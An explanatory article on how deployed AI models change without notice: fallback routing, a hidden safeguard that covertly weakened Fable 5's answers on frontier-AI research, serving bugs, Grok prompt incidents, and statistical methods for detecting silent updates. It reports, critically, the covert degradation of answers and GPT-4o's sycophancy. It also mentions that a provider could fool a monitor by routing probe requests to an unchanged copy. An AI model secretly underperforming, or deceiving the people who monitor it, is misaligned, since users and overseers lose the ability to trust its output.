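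Users can turn off automatic switching. A blocked request then pauses the conversation, and the user can either edit the message or send it to a weaker model. API customers get no substitute model unless they set one up.

Anthropic has changed the classifiers several times. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), about the model's return on 1 July after a suspension, warned that a new cybersecurity classifier would stop more harmless requests during routine coding. In August, Anthropic reduced biology fallbacks by about 85 percent in its own tests, according to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). By then, biology fallbacks went to Claude Opus 5, while requests about offensive cybersecurity still went to Opus 4.8.

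*Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that Opus 5 also has a fallback, passing flagged cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8. A chat could therefore begin on Fable 5, move to Opus 5 after a question about toxicology, and reach Opus 4.8 after a question about malware.

### The hidden limits on AI research

Fable 5 also launched with a safeguard that could deliberately weaken its answers to requests about developing frontier AI models, such as building the systems used to train them. Users got no notice and had no way to tell when this happened. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reported that Anthropic had disclosed the measure in a paragraph of a 319-page system card.

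Fortune (2026) described Fable 5 as defaulting to a less capable model for certain requests, but according to Goldman's more detailed account, Fable 5 still answered them itself, with "interventions to limit Claude's effectiveness". If Goldman is right, a label naming the model would have been accurate but misleading, because it would not have disclosed those interventions.

Researchers and developers objected within hours, and the next day Anthropic announced that these requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8 like the others. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the company's explanation. Anthropic said that people can probe a visible safeguard for weaknesses, so making one robust takes time. It could aim a hidden safeguard more narrowly and release the model sooner with few false alarms. The company apologised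 and called its choice of a hidden safeguard "the wrong tradeoff".

### How many requests, and what users were told

The companies' figures for these measures use different units:

| Measure | Share affected | What users could see |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT safety routing, September 2025 | No figure in the announcements | The active model's name, if they asked |
| Fable 5 fallback at launch | Under 5% of sessions, on average | A notice each time |
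| Fable 5 hidden limits at launch | About 0.03% of traffic, as an estimate | Nothing in the conversation |

The share of requests that Opus answers depends on how long users stay on it, as well as on how many sessions fall back to it. Suppose every session has ten turns and 5 percent of sessions fall back from Fable 5 to Opus at turn 4. If those users never switch back, Opus answers seven turns in each of these sessions, or 3.5 percent of all requests. If they switch back after one reply and stay on Fable 5, Opus answers 0.5 percent.

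The average also doesn't show how much the rate differs between users. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, so a biologist might have encountered the fallback constantly and a novelist not at all. Some of Anthropic's later changes raised the rate and others lowered it, and the 85 percent reduction applies only to biology. Outsiders can't work out the new total without knowing biology's share of all fallbacks.

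### Safety, consent and notice

A person in a crisis is unlikely to stop and pick a safer model from a menu, so a router can help by switching models for them. Keeman and Keeman's tests only partly support OpenAI's policy, because the newer models were better at noticing a crisis but GPT-4o gave safer advice.

Anthropic argued, in part, that waiting for more precise biology classifiers would have delayed Fable 5 by weeks or months. Releasing it with broad classifiers let most people use the model sooner, and those whose requests the classifiers blocked usually got an answer from Opus instead of a refusal. This tradeoff is reasonable for someone asking about recipes or contracts, but less so for a researcher whose whole field was blocked.

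The main objection to OpenAI's system is that subscribers had chosen GPT-4o, often for the very conversations that the router sent to another model. Some of the protesters in Wu's study made this complaint. OpenAI had announced the policy beforehand, but users couldn't tell from a general announcement which replies came from another model. Anthropic's hidden limits had a more serious version of the same problem. The system card disclosed the limits, but a researcher who got a poor answer couldn't tell whether the limits had caused it or Fable 5 had simply failed. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it "appalling" to lose access in such an underhand way.

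One argument against telling users about a change of model is that someone in distress might take the message as a rejection. Another is that someone trying to misuse a model could use the notices to learn what gets past the classifier. But the risk of misuse hardly applies to a conversation about grief, and a small label under the reply would be less jarring than an interruption. ChatGPT already had a place for such a label beside the Regenerate button.

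Letting users refuse a switch is harder. Anthropic's setting allows it without weakening the safeguard, because a user who declines the substitute still doesn't get Fable 5's answer to the blocked request. If OpenAI copied this for sensitive conversations, ChatGPT would stop replying to someone who had just described being in acute distress, which could be worse than an unwanted change of model. If OpenAI let GPT-4o continue instead, the people it was most worried about could opt out of the protection.

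## Changed behaviour from unchanged weights

When ChatGPT's router moved a conversation from GPT-4o to GPT-5 Instant, the next reply came from a different set of weights. Providers can also change a model's replies by changing its serving configuration while keeping the same checkpoint file, which stores the weights. The weights determine the probability of every possible next token given the text so far, and the serving configuration determines the rest, including how the software picks a token.

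In April 2024, users complained that Claude 3 had got worse since its launch. Jason Clinton of Anthropic responded in a statement, reproduced by Willison, that the model file "never changes" and that tens of thousands of servers were loading the same file and running exactly the same software. Clinton saw nowhere that "drift could happen". Anthropic has since reported two periods in which Claude's answers did get worse, and it traced both to the systems around the models.

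### Three faults in August and September 2025

Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of processor (Amazon's Trainium chips, Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs), and each needs its own software. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults that overlapped that summer.

The first began on 5 August, when Anthropic's routing software started sending some short requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to the wrong servers. Those servers had been set up for a coming context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) of one million tokens. At first, about 0.8 percent of Sonnet 4 requests were misrouted. On 29 August, a routine change to load balancing, which spreads requests across servers, accidentally sent many more short requests to the long-context servers. The share peaked at 16 percent during one hour on 31 August. Anthropic corrected the routing on 4 September,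 but the fix did not reach all of its own platform until 16 September, or Amazon's Bedrock until 18 September.

Few Sonnet 4 requests made through other companies' platforms were misrouted. The share peaked at 0.18 percent on Amazon Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004 percent on Google's Vertex AI.

Anthropic did not explain why the long-context servers gave worse answers to short requests. Some readers on the programming forum Hacker News suspected a technique that lets a model handle longer texts but can make it worse on short ones. Kellogg (2025), in *Anthropic full postmortem*, presumed that the servers ran a differently trained version of the model. If so, the misrouted requests reached a different checkpoint, and this fault was an accidental change of model. The other two faults are clearer cases of unchanged weights.

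On 25 August, Anthropic put a faulty configuration on its TPU servers. A setting meant to speed up calculations occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that rarely fit the context, so an English answer might contain a Thai greeting, or code might contain an obvious syntax error. The fault affected Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September, when Anthropic rolled the configuration back.

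The third fault affected the choice of the next token. The software keeps only the most probable tokens, enough for their probabilities to add up to a threshold, usually 0.99 or 0.999, and picks one of them at random. Finding these tokens takes time because each model is spread across dozens of chips, so on TPUs Anthropic used a fast approximate search. A bug in the compiler, which translates code into instructions for the chips, sometimes made this search miss the most probable token.

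In an invented example, a model completing "The capital of France is" gives "Paris" a probability of 0.96, "a" 0.02 and everything else 0.02 in total. If the search loses "Paris", the software has to pick from the remaining 0.04, and "a" has a 50% chance of being chosen. The user can then get a strange answer even though the weights produced the right probabilities.

Anthropic's engineers had found a related problem in December 2024. Some steps used 16-bit numbers and others 32-bit ones, so different steps could rank different tokens as the most probable. (In the 16-bit format, 0.400 and 0.401 round to the same value.) The engineers added a workaround, which they removed in late August 2025 after fixing the mismatch because they thought they no longer needed it. But the workaround had also been hiding the bug in the approximate search. That bug appeared only with certain model configurations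 and batch sizes (the number of requests a server handles together), and the same prompt could work in one request and fail in the next. Switching on debugging tools could also make the bug appear or disappear.

Anthropic confirmed that the third fault affected Claude Haiku 3.5 and thought it might have affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3, but gave no percentage. It withdrew the new code from all three models, then switched to an exact search with more 32-bit arithmetic. It warned that this could slightly change which tokens fall inside the threshold, and that a few customers might want to adjust their settings. These models may therefore not have behaved exactly as they had in July, even after the repair.

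### From 0.8 percent of requests to 30 percent of users

About 30 percent of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, while requests were going astray had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. That seems hard to square with a rate that began at 0.8 percent, but one figure counts people and the other counts requests. If every request has an independent 0.8 percent chance of going astray, the chance that a user who sends n requests has at least one misrouted is

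1 − 0.992ⁿ

For 45 requests, the chance is 30 percent. A programmer using Claude Code can easily send that many in a day, because it makes repeated requests while it works on a task. At the worst hour's rate of 16 percent, the chance would be 29 percent for two requests.

The requests were not independent, though, because Anthropic's routing is "sticky". Once a request had gone to the wrong server, the same server was likely to handle the follow-up messages. The table compares independent routing with the extreme case, where the router picks one server for the whole conversation. Both cases assume a user who sends 45 requests at the 0.8 percent rate.

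| Assumption | Chance of at least one misrouted request | Average number misrouted, if any |
|---|---|---|
| Each request routed separately | 30% | 1.2 |
| Three conversations of 15 requests, each routed once | 2.4% | 15 |

Both rows have the same expected number of misrouted requests, 0.36 per user, but sticky routing concentrates them on fewer people, each of whom is affected much more. The true pattern was somewhere between the rows. The 30 percent figure also reflects heavier use by some people and the higher rates after 29 August, so it does not imply that a typical user sent 45 requests.

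One reader on Hacker News argued that a single bad message is "basically nothing". Others replied, more convincingly, that "at least one" has no upper limit, and that many of those users had probably received several because of sticky routing. Anthropic published the share of users affected but not the number of misrouted messages per user, which would have settled the question.

### Why Anthropic was slow to find them

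Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), a notice on its status page, gave dates and model names for two of the faults on 9 September, 35 days after the first began. Until Anthropic told users about them, the faults were in effect accidental silent updates.

Anthropic normally checks changes with benchmarks and safety tests, then tries them on a small group before a wide release. Its evaluations missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake and still reaches the right result. The results also varied considerably by chance, which can hide a small drop. Privacy rules kept engineers from reading the conversations in which the faults had appeared unless users had submitted them as feedback. Because each fault had different symptoms on different hardware, the complaints were inconsistent. When complaints surged on 29 August, nobody at first connected them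 with that day's load-balancing change.

InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes the programmer Mike Hearn, who was struck by the apparent lack of unit tests (small automatic checks on individual pieces of code). A check that the search always returns the most probable token seems an obvious one, though it might still have missed this bug, which depended on batch size and on whatever ran before and after.

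Many users had suspected Anthropic of weakening Claude on purpose to save money. The company denied ever reducing quality because of demand, time of day or server load. The technical detail makes the denial believable, since inserting Thai words into English answers would be an unlikely way to save money. But the denial concerns only the company's intentions, and users were right that the answers had become worse.

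### Three product changes in March and April 2026

The next decline affected Claude Code and two related products. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April 2026, traces it to three changes and says the API was unaffected. During those weeks, Claude Opus 4.6 could therefore perform worse in Claude Code than through the API.

On 4 March, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort, which controls how long the model thinks, from high to medium. On high, the model sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed to have frozen. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, posting on Hacker News as bcherny, dated the change to 3 March and said that users saw a message about it and could opt out, so it was not silent. Most people kept the new default even after Anthropic made the setting more prominent. Users complained that Claude Code seemed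 less intelligent, and on 7 April Anthropic reversed the change, which it called "the wrong tradeoff".

The second change went wrong because of a bug. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation so the model can see why it made each edit. The service discards the stored results of processing a conversation when the user is inactive, so a user who returns after an hour has to pay to process all of it again. On 26 March, Anthropic tried to reduce this reprocessing by deleting old reasoning once, when such a user returned. Instead, the program deleted it at every turn for the rest of the session, leaving only the latest block of reasoning.

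As the record of its reasoning shrank, the model repeated itself, forgot things and made odd tool choices. Each deletion also changed the stored text, so the service had to process more of it from scratch, and Anthropic thinks this is why some users reached their usage limits early. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April in version 2.1.101 of Claude Code.

On 16 April, the day it released Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic added a line to Claude Code's system prompt. Opus 4.7 tended to be wordy, and the line limited it to 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in a final answer, unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal tests had found no harm. Anthropic later ran a wider set of tests, removing lines from the prompt to see the effect of each, and one test showed a 3 percent drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. It removed the line on 20 April.

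A Reddit user later claimed that the instructions were still there, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints to Three* (2026). The user quoted phrases such as "short and concise" rather than the word limits that Anthropic described, so the company may have removed those limits and kept other requests for brevity.

### How three changes looked like one decline

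Each change had its own dates and affected different people:

| Dates in 2026 | Change in force | Claude Code users affected |
|---|---|---|
| 4–25 March | Medium effort | Those who kept the default |
| 26 March–6 April | Medium effort and the deletion bug | Those who kept the default, and those who returned to an idle session |
| 7–9 April | Deletion bug | Those who returned to an idle session |
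| 10–15 April | None of the three | Only those still on an older version of the program, if any |
| 16–19 April | Word limits | All users of Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 |

A programmer who had chosen high effort and never took long breaks would have noticed nothing until 16 April. A colleague who kept the default and often stopped for lunch would have had trouble from early March, more from 26 March, and then a few good days before the word limits arrived. They could not have worked out the causes by comparing notes, and taken together, their complaints would have made the tool seem to be getting worse in no particular pattern. Anyone who switched to Opus 4.7 on its first day could also have blamed the new model.

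Anthropic's tests of the first change showed slightly lower intelligence at medium effort. The company accepted that in return for speed, but misjudged what users wanted. It missed the deletion bug because the bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle for over an hour, and because two unrelated experiments made it harder to find, one of which suppressed it in most command-line sessions. Many staff were also using a test build of Claude Code instead of the public one. The original tests of the word limits were too narrow to detect the problem they caused.

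The bug had passed human and automated code review. When Anthropic later had its models review the faulty code and the related code, Opus 4.7 found the bug and Opus 4.6 did not. The company has promised wider tests for every change to the system prompt, gradual rollouts for changes that might affect intelligence, and more staff on the public build.

By then Anthropic had lost some goodwill. Fortune (2026) reported that some users said they felt "gaslit" by the company's earlier responses and had cancelled their subscriptions. One commenter quoted by InfoQ suspected that Anthropic had deleted old reasoning to save itself money and was using speed as an excuse. Anthropic mentioned both speed and the cost to users in its account, and reducing processing presumably saves the company money too.

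The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls* concludes that when users think a model has declined, the cause is often a change in tools or infrastructure. Both of Anthropic's reports describe cases like this. But the sycophancy of GPT-4o in April 2025 came from the weights, and OpenAI had to restore older ones to remove it. A user who notices a decline therefore can't assume either cause.

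### Image repairs at OpenAI

OpenAI released GPT-5.4 on 5 March 2026. Eight days later, it updated the model's image encoder, which converts pictures into numbers that the model can process, to fix what it called a small bug. It kept the model's name and told customers that some uses might improve and that they did not need to do anything. The bug it fixed in GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna that September was probably more serious, since OpenAI advised customers to rerun their evaluations and retry any affected work.

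These repairs may have changed some of the weights. An image encoder usually has its own weights, and OpenAI did not say whether it had changed those or only the surrounding code. It was more explicit in February 2026, when it made GPT-5.2 about 40 percent faster and said the model and its weights were unchanged.

The October update of GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna probably introduced new weights. On 7 October, OpenAI published a separate safety report for the update, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), with sections on training, invented facts and resistance to manipulation. A company would be unlikely to publish such a report for a bug fix. The changelog for the same day records only a new model behind chat-latest, which suggests that the update was for ChatGPT and that the API names still pointed to the same models as before.

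### Grok's instructions

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had three incidents in 2025 that show how far instructions alone can change a chatbot. In February, users found that the system prompt of its Grok chatbot told it to ignore sources accusing Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. xAI blamed an employee who had acted without approval, and removed the line. On 14 May, someone made an unauthorised change to the prompt of the version that answers posts on X, and Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies about unrelated subjects. xAI started publishing its prompts after that.

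In July, Grok praised Hitler and posted antisemitic remarks. xAI attributed this to an update, live for 16 hours, that included instructions to match the tone of other people's posts and not to worry about causing offence. xAI said the update was independent of the underlying language model. Outsiders have only the company's word for this, but it is plausible because an instruction to copy the tone of extremist posts would push most models towards similar remarks.

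### Whether a changed configuration is a new version

There is a good case that a change in behaviour without a change in weights does not make a new version. Anthropic did not retrain Opus 4.6 in April 2026, and it undid each change within days or weeks without altering the weights. Willison (2026), in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, concluded that the models themselves "were not to blame". If every edit to a prompt made a new version, a busy service would go through hundreds a year, including accidental ones that lasted a few hours, and version names would become useless to customers. Defining a version by its weights also gives a yes-or-no answer, because two files of weights are either identical or not, though usually only the provider can check.

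A model whose behaviour changes while its weights stay the same could be called a new version, because people use version names mostly to predict how a model will behave. OpenAI advises rerunning evaluations, as a customer would expect for a new release. One commenter in InfoQ's account of the April changes felt deceived that Anthropic had changed the prompt after publishing test results obtained with an older one.

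Configuration can also affect performance more than the choice of model does. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) compares GPT-5.6 Sol's scores on a set of puzzle games using the benchmark's official software and using OpenAI's own. OpenAI's software kept the model's earlier reasoning and turned on compaction, a way of shortening a long conversation so that the model can continue it. These settings tripled the score. On one game, no leading model had got past the first level with the official software, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels with OpenAI's. One of these settings, keeping earlier reasoning, is the opposite of the Claude Code bug, which discarded it.

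The effective number of versions depends on whether "version" means a checkpoint or a configuration. In the worst hour of August 2025, 84 percent of Sonnet 4 requests went to the right servers and 16 percent to the wrong ones. Assuming both groups of servers held the same weights, the effective number of checkpoints was 1. Counting the two groups as separate configurations gives 1 / (0.84² + 0.16²), or about 1.37. The figure would be higher if each type of hardware also counted separately.

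Both meanings are needed, because someone who wants to know how a model was made or whether it still exists needs to identify the weights, while a test result depends on both the weights and the configuration. It would therefore be more useful to name both, as "Opus 4.6 in Claude Code 2.1.101" does. That label is still incomplete, because the program's version number does not cover changes on Anthropic's servers. After the 2025 faults, a reader on Hacker News suggested that Anthropic at least tell users which of its three hardware platforms had handled their requests, using simple labels such as A, B and C.

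OpenAI has offered something similar, a field called system_fingerprint that its API returns with an answer. Pan (2026) describes it in *The deterministic seed your provider treated as a hint not a contract*. If the field changes while the model name stays the same, the customer knows that OpenAI has altered something in its systems that could affect results. The fingerprint doesn't show what changed or whether the answers got better or worse, so the customer still has to run tests. Pan finds that instead of using the fingerprint this way, most teams check whether a new answer exactly matches an old one. That check can fail even when the fingerprint is the same, because OpenAI promises only that matching requests will "mostly" give identical results.

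## Measuring undisclosed changes from outside

OpenAI's fingerprint field helps customers only when OpenAI's systems report a change. Researchers have also built tests that need no help from the provider. These tests send a service the same requests over a long period and compare the responses. They need enough responses to tell a real change from chance variation, and must be cheap enough to run for months.

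### ChatGPT in March and June 2023

The best-known early comparison is *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), which tested the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on eight kinds of task. One task was to think step by step and then say whether a number such as 17,077 is prime. GPT-4's accuracy on 1,000 of these questions fell from 84.0 percent in March to 51.1 percent in June, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6 to 76.2 percent. GPT-4 also answered far fewer opinion survey questions in June, but got better at questions that require combining several facts.

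Zou said in Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* that it was very difficult to say in general whether either model was getting better or worse, although some headline writers said ChatGPT was becoming stupider.

*Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (2023), an essay written in response to the study, argues that a change in behaviour is not a loss of ability. A model gets its abilities in pre-training, which developers don't repeat, and later fine-tuning affects whether it shows them. The first version of the study tested only prime numbers, so a model that answered "prime" every time would have scored 100%. The essay adds a test on 500 composite (non-prime) numbers, in which the March version of GPT-4 almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "composite".

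Chen and colleagues then added 500 composite numbers, and the revised results mostly support the objection. GPT-4's score on the primes fell from 97.6 to 2.4 percent, while its score on the composites rose from 70.4 to 99.8 percent. Easily recognised composites may explain the March version's 70.4 percent, which seems too high for a model that always guesses "prime". More than half of the composites in the range they used are even, whereas the essay's test excluded every number with a factor below 30.

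Still, the June version had lost a useful behavior. Asking the March version to think step by step raised its accuracy from 59.6 to 84.0 percent, but the June version did not follow the instruction, and its average answer shrank from 638 characters to about 4. A customer whose program relied on that instruction would have got worse results, regardless of how well the model could have done with a different prompt. Similarly, the share of GPT-4's programs that ran exactly as written fell from 52 to 10 percent, largely because the June version added text around the code, so the drop is weak evidence about whether the code was correct.

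The study has a more basic limitation as evidence of silent updates. OpenAI offered the March and June versions as separate snapshots, so the comparison shows that two releases differed, not that a model changed while its name stayed the same. Detecting a silent change requires testing one endpoint repeatedly, which is expensive with benchmarks. A project called DailyBench tried this in 2025, testing five models four times a day, but stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

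### The first token after "x"

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, found a far cheaper signal. Along with the answer, some APIs return the natural logarithms of the highest next-token probabilities. A probability of 0.61 has a logarithm of about −0.5, and a probability of 0.20 has one of about −1.6. The text of an answer shows only which token the model picked, while these log probabilities also show how close the others came. The method has five steps:

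1. Send the single letter "x" and ask for one token of output.
2. Record the log probabilities the API returns, which cover the 5 to 20 likeliest tokens, depending on the provider.
3. Repeat this many times, then average each token's log probability over an earlier period and a later one. If a response leaves out a token, use the lowest value in that response, since the missing value can't be higher.
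4. For each token, take the absolute difference between the two averages. The mean of these differences is the test statistic, S.
5. Run a permutation test to find out how often chance alone would produce an S that large.

If a₁ to aₖ are the averages for k tokens in the earlier period and b₁ to bₖ are those in the later one, then

S = (|a₁ − b₁| + |a₂ − b₂| + … + |aₖ − bₖ|) / k

Here is an invented example with three tokens and three responses from each period:

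| Response | "The" | "I" | "X" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier, 1 | −0.48 | −1.65 | −2.30 |
| Earlier, 2 | −0.50 | −1.60 | −2.35 |
| Earlier, 3 | −0.52 | −1.55 | −2.25 |
| **Earlier average** | −0.50 | −1.60 | −2.30 |
| Later, 1 | −0.68 | −1.25 | −2.20 |
| Later, 2 | −0.70 | −1.30 | −2.15 |
| Later, 3 | −0.72 | −1.35 | −2.25 |
| **Later average** | −0.70 | −1.30 | −2.20 |
| **Difference** | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.10 |

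S is (0.20 + 0.30 + 0.10) / 3, or 0.20. If nothing has changed, it should not matter which responses came from which period, so the permutation test pools all six and divides them into two groups of three in each of the 20 possible ways. Only the real division and the same division with the groups swapped give an S of 0.20 or more. The p-value is 2/20, or 0.10, which is too high to rule out chance by the usual standard of 0.05.

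Collecting more responses solves this problem. Ten responses from each period can be divided into two groups of ten in 184,756 ways, so an equally clean separation would have a p-value of about 0.00001. Because there are so many divisions, the software tries a random selection of them instead of all of them.

### Why identical requests give different numbers

The test needs statistics because log probabilities vary even when the provider has changed nothing. When Chauvin and colleagues sent "x" to GPT-4.1 over two weeks in August 2025, each token's log probability fluctuated around its average. Random sampling can't explain this, because the model calculates the probabilities before a token is sampled.

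According to a paper from the company Thinking Machines, quoted by Willison (2025), nearly all model services give different results for identical requests, mainly because batch size varies. Batch size depends on how busy the servers are, and a different batch size can change the order of the calculations and therefore the rounding. Successive requests may also go to different processors, which adds more variation.

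A monitor that raised an alarm whenever two sets of numbers differed would do so constantly. Even the permutation test could raise false alarms, because it assumes that responses from the two periods are interchangeable when nothing has changed. Comparing whole days removes the difference between night and afternoon, but responses from a quiet Sunday could still differ systematically from those on a busy Monday, even with the same weights and software.

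### Accuracy and cost against two rivals

To measure accuracy, Chauvin and colleagues took five open-weight models and made 58 altered versions of each by training them further, deleting some of their weights or adding random noise. They compared their method with two others. One uses 100 multiple-choice algebra questions from the MMLU benchmark, and the other, model equality testing, compares the text of replies to 25 prompts.

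| Method | AUC | Yearly cost of hourly monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model equality testing | 0.670 | $146 |

AUC is the chance that a method gives a higher score to a changed model than to an unchanged one. A perfect method has an AUC of 1, and random guessing has an AUC of 0.5. The new method's lead over the algebra questions is uncertain because the 95 percent ranges overlap (0.864 to 0.958 and 0.802 to 0.944). It is clearly cheaper, though, by a factor of over 1,000 compared with either rival at GPT-4.1's prices.

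It was also much better at finding small changes. It could reliably tell when about one weight in a thousand was missing, while the algebra questions needed about one in 16 and model equality testing needed half. It could often detect that a model had trained on just one extra example. All three methods were poor at detecting LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that changes the model much less. The largest model tested had 8 billion weights, so the scores may not apply exactly to the bigger models that companies sell.

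### 189 endpoints, once an hour

At that price, Chauvin and colleagues could afford to monitor 189 endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months in 2025, collecting over 1.7 million responses. They could include only endpoints that return log probabilities, about 23 percent of those they could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers. Anthropic was not among the ten providers, so the study does not cover the faults that affected Claude that summer.

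For each endpoint, they compared one day's 24 responses with the next day's. They reported a suspected change only when S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. An S of 1.0 means the returned tokens had typically become about 2.7 times more likely or less likely. The change in the invented example, where S was 0.20, would go unreported no matter how many responses confirmed it. Such a strict rule should prevent most false alarms, but it also misses many changes that the laboratory tests would have detected.

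The study found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints. In the table, an endpoint-year means one endpoint watched for a year, or two watched for six months each.

| Provider | Endpoints | Endpoint-years | Suspected changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chutes | 71 | 13.0 | 11 |
| Fireworks | 14 | 4.1 | 9 |
| Nebius | 36 | 8.2 | 7 |
| Lambda | 18 | 3.2 | 6 |
| Azure | 4 | 1.6 | 2 |
| Crusoe | 4 | 1.1 | 1 |
| xAI | 14 | 2.8 | 1 |
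| OpenAI | 19 | 6.9 | 0 |
| Hyperbolic | 8 | 1.8 | 0 |
| DeepSeek | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| **Total** | 189 | 42.8 | 37 |

Of the 37 changes, 34 affected open-weight models, partly because most of the endpoints served such models. Assuming that all the endpoints at OpenAI, Azure and xAI served closed models and all the others served open ones, the open models still had about four times as many suspected changes per endpoint-year (1.08 versus 0.27). A host can change the precision, software or hardware it uses to run a model even when the model's weights are public.

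The number of separate events may be slightly lower than 37. Two of the changes appeared on both the free and the paid endpoint for the same model, which suggests that the provider made one change to both.

Chauvin and colleagues asked some providers about suspected changes. Lambda and Nebius replied that they could not share details, though Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. xAI and Fireworks did not reply. No provider confirmed any of the study's 37 suspected changes.

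### What zero changes in 6.9 years allows

OpenAI's result fits its promise that snapshots behave consistently. One of the endpoints with no detected change was gpt-4o-2024-08-06, which the study followed from June to December 2025. But no changes in 6.9 endpoint-years does not mean a rate of zero. If changes happen independently at a constant rate of r per endpoint-year, the chance of seeing none in 6.9 endpoint-years is

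e^(−6.9r)

This chance falls to 5 percent when r is about 0.43. So at 95 percent confidence, each OpenAI endpoint could have changed up to 0.43 times a year, or once every 2.3 years, which would be about eight changes a year across all 19 endpoints. OpenAI still seems to have been steadier than the group as a whole, which averaged 0.86 changes per endpoint per year. At that rate, the chance of seeing no changes at OpenAI would have been about 0.3 percent.

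The assumption of independence is doubtful, because one software update could reach many of OpenAI's endpoints at once. If every change reached all 19, the study would amount to watching a single system for four to six months, and the upper limit would rise to between six and nine changes a year. The limit covers only changes large enough to pass the strict rule, and it does not apply to ChatGPT, which OpenAI updates separately.

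Azure also sells OpenAI's models, and its four endpoints had two suspected changes in 1.6 endpoint-years, at least one of them on GPT-4o. If Azure and OpenAI had the same underlying rate of changes, the chance that both would fall on Azure is (1.6 / 8.5)², or about 3.5 percent. This is some evidence that OpenAI's models were less stable on Azure, but it rests on only two events, and the comparison stands out only because the results looked different.

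### Causes, quality and evasion

An alert shows that the probabilities have changed, but not why. The provider may have loaded new weights, rounded the old ones to fewer digits, edited a system prompt or moved the model to different processors. For one model on Chutes, the tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same. Chauvin and colleagues think this was a superficial change in how the software converts text into tokens. For DeepSeek-R1 on Crusoe, a different token became the most likely one. That looks more serious, but the data aren't enough to determine the cause in either case.

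An alert also doesn't show whether the answers got worse, because fixing a bug moves the probabilities just as introducing one does. It makes sense to use the method to detect changes, then run a benchmark after each alert to check quality. DailyBench would have cost much less to run this way, since it ran full tests every day whether or not anything had changed.

The method can miss some changes. If a provider made a model stop writing sooner to save money, the first token might stay the same. A dishonest provider could also recognise one-letter requests and send them to an unchanged copy, although it would risk its reputation if anyone found out. Providers can also make monitoring harder without meaning to. On 24 September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output for GPT-4.1 requests sent through OpenRouter, but not for those sent directly to its own API. Contract terms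 may also restrict testing.

### Nearly tied tokens

Most endpoints do not return log probabilities, so *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method that uses only the output text. The method depends on temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model picks each token. If one token's raw score is d higher than another's, then at temperature T the first is e^(d/T) times as likely as the second.

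Suppose two tokens are tied, and a small update puts one ahead by 0.05 in logits. At a temperature of 1, its share rises from 50 percent to about 51 percent, which would take thousands of responses to notice. At a temperature of 0.01, its share rises to over 99 percent, and a few responses are enough. When one token is already well ahead, a low temperature hides the update, because the model gives the same answer before and after it.

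Chauvin and colleagues call a prompt with tied or nearly tied top tokens a border input. To find some, they send many one-token prompts three times each at temperature zero and keep those that get more than one answer. Rounding creates many exact ties that would otherwise almost never occur, and varying server load then changes which of the tied tokens is returned. The same randomness that complicates log-probability tracking therefore makes border inputs easy to find.

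The next step is to send each border input 50 times to record its usual answers, then send it again later to compare the answers. In the simplest version of the test, an answer that appears in only one of the two sets counts as a sign of change. This can cause false alarms when there are few new responses. If two answers are equally likely, three new responses will all be the same 25 percent of the time, so one of the usual answers will be missing even though nothing has changed. With ten new responses, the chance falls to about 0.2 percent.

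In laboratory tests, five border inputs with three responses each gave an AUC of 0.90. Hourly monitoring with this method would cost about $2.20 a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $67 for the best other text-only method, which reached an AUC of 0.88. Log-probability tracking is still cheaper where an API allows it.

The live results are more limited. Chauvin and colleagues searched 131 endpoints, covering 78 models, and found border inputs on 78 percent of them. In an earlier trial, they checked 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days. To avoid false alarms, they counted a change only if the answers stayed close to the original pattern for at least four days and then departed from it for at least four more. Eight endpoints met this standard.

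One of the eight changes matches a public record. On 29 January 2026, Together AI announced in its changelog that it was redirecting requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, a different model about twice the size. This match is the best confirmation of either method on a live service. The update was announced, so it wasn't silent, but a customer who didn't read the changelog would have received a new model under the old name. Two other changes, both to DeepSeek-V3-0324, may reflect similar replacements at other hosts.

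Eight changes in 53 endpoints over 23 days is about 2.4 per endpoint-year, nearly three times the rate in the log-probability study. This does not show that changes became more common, because the two studies covered different endpoints and used different rules, and eight is a small number.

### Two models behind one endpoint

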